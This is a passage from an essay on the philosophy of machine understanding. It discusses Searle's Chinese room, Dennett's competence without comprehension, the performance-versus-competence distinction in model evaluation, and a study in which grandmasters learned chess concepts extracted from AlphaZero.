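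Neither argument is decisive. A quiz contestant can answer correctly by guessing, so Cappelen and Dever move too quickly from answering to knowing. But their opponents would need to show that a system that completes patterns cannot also have beliefs, and describing how it was trained does not show that. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* warned against both reading human traits into a model's output too easily and dismissing an ability because the model achieves it in an unfamiliar way. This favours looking at particular cases. It is more reasonable to say that a model believes something if it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, draws sensible conclusions from that answer, and changes it when given good evidence. A model may pass these tests on some subjects but not others.

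### Winning without understanding

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and feelings, and know that it had done so. Maguire and colleagues object that if behaviour were never evidence of intelligence, people could not recognise intelligence in one another.

John Searle made a more precise argument in 1980 with his Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English that tell him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. His replies look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. In 1999 he told a similar story about chess. The man follows rules for symbols that, unknown to him,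 stand for positions on a board, and he wins games without understanding anything about chess.

The man in Searle's Chinese room is in much the same position as the child who works through a chess program by hand. The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Critics reply that this doesn't settle the matter, because the man might not be aware of everything that goes on in his head.

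The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that Searle's story persuades people only because they imagine a rule book far too simple for the task. Termites build elaborate mounds without a plan, and natural selection produced wings without understanding flight. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". He liked to quote a critic of Darwin who, in 1868, found it absurd that, on Darwin's theory, someone could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how. Dennett thought this claim was true and important. He also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and grows out of many simpler competences.

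Searle and Dennett could agree that a program might beat its programmers at chess without understanding the game. They would disagree about whether it understood chess if it were also better than its programmers at explaining moves, teaching beginners and finding the flaw in a plan. Dennett thinks understanding consists of abilities like these. Searle thinks a program could have them all and understand nothing, much like Block's table machine. He would say the same of programs that calculate their replies.

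### What failures show

A system's mistakes need as much interpretation as its successes. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from underlying ability, which they call competence and which is close to what evaluators call capability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf point out that a student may pass a test by cheating or fail it because of anxiety, and that psychologists allow for both when they test people. The two say that researchers who test language models use the distinction almost entirely to explain away good results and hardly ever to excuse bad ones.

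In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) asks when a machine's strange mistakes show a deep difference from people and when they show only a superficial one. For example, an image-recognition program may misread a photograph after someone changes it too slightly for people to notice. People avoid the mistake partly because they cannot see the change, so their success is not good evidence that they understand the picture better.

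Comparisons can also go wrong when people judge animals and machines against an inflated idea of human ability, a habit Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies this idea to tests of grammar, where a researcher may expect a model to be nearly perfect before crediting it with a human-like grasp of grammar, while ignoring the mistakes that people make. The paper suggests two remedies. If accidental interference causes some of a model's errors, the researcher might discount them as she would a person's. If human errors reveal more about human ability than linguists have assumed, she should count those errors too, and test people and models under matching conditions.

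These warnings do not mean that every failure is a slip. In 2006 the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move and lost to a computer. Nobody concluded that he did not understand checkmate, because he would have seen it at once on almost any other day. KataGo's losses to the ring attack are much better evidence of a gap in competence, because extra training did not end them, although they do not show that the amateur who beat it understood Go better overall. To compare a creator and her system fairly, one would check whether the mistakes of each go away with another attempt, more time or a clearer question.

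### Lessons from AlphaZero

If a system knows something its creators do not, they might be able to learn it from the system. Researchers tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the program's neural network, even though it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have.

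They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a pattern of activity in the network. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a *v* with as few large numbers as possible such that

*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

at every step, where *z*<sup>+</sup> is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and *z*<sup>−</sup> its activity along a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A concept of this kind is more present in the plan AlphaZero chose than in the plans it turned down. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

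The researchers filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. First, they taught each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had rarely chosen the finished program's moves in the relevant positions, and checked whether that version improved on new examples. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

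Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, with four positions for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers never described the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
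|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one position, a grandmaster made the natural move of bringing his bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked a pawn advance, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better game, but would be lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions based on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

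After the lessons, scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but missed it in a similar position afterwards. He rejected the move because his opponent could keep an extra pawn, whereas AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces.

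Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if, by their own counts, eight concepts improved, two got worse and the total gain was 11 positions, the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence is weaker than they report.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The test positions varied in difficulty, and the lessons may have prompted the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general. The researchers had checked for something similar with their artificial students by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such comparison group for the grandmasters. Answers also counted as "correct" if they matched AlphaZero's choice, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. Schut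 and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

Even so, the study is good evidence that AlphaZero had know-how its programmers lacked. Before the lessons, some of the best players in the world missed AlphaZero's move in three-quarters of the positions, and the programmers would presumably have missed more. The study is weaker evidence that AlphaZero had knowledge no person had. The novelty test compared the concepts with a sample of grandmasters' games, which cannot contain everything people know about chess. Many of the individual ideas were also familiar, and it was mostly the way AlphaZero combined them that seemed new to the grandmasters.

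Maguire and colleagues also claim that machines can inform individual people but never humanity as a whole, because machines only store and reuse human work. The result does count against this claim. People designed AlphaZero's learning method, but nobody gave it the plan with the bishop. If that plan was new to everyone, humanity learned something from a machine it had built.

The lessons used examples, which fits Ryle's view that experts can only show what they know, and that pupils acquire a skill by practising it and having their mistakes corrected. Stanley and Williamson could say that the grandmasters learned a fact: that a certain way of playing works in a certain kind of position. Either way, people can learn from AlphaZero without first deciding whether it has beliefs, just as they can learn a sum from a calculator.
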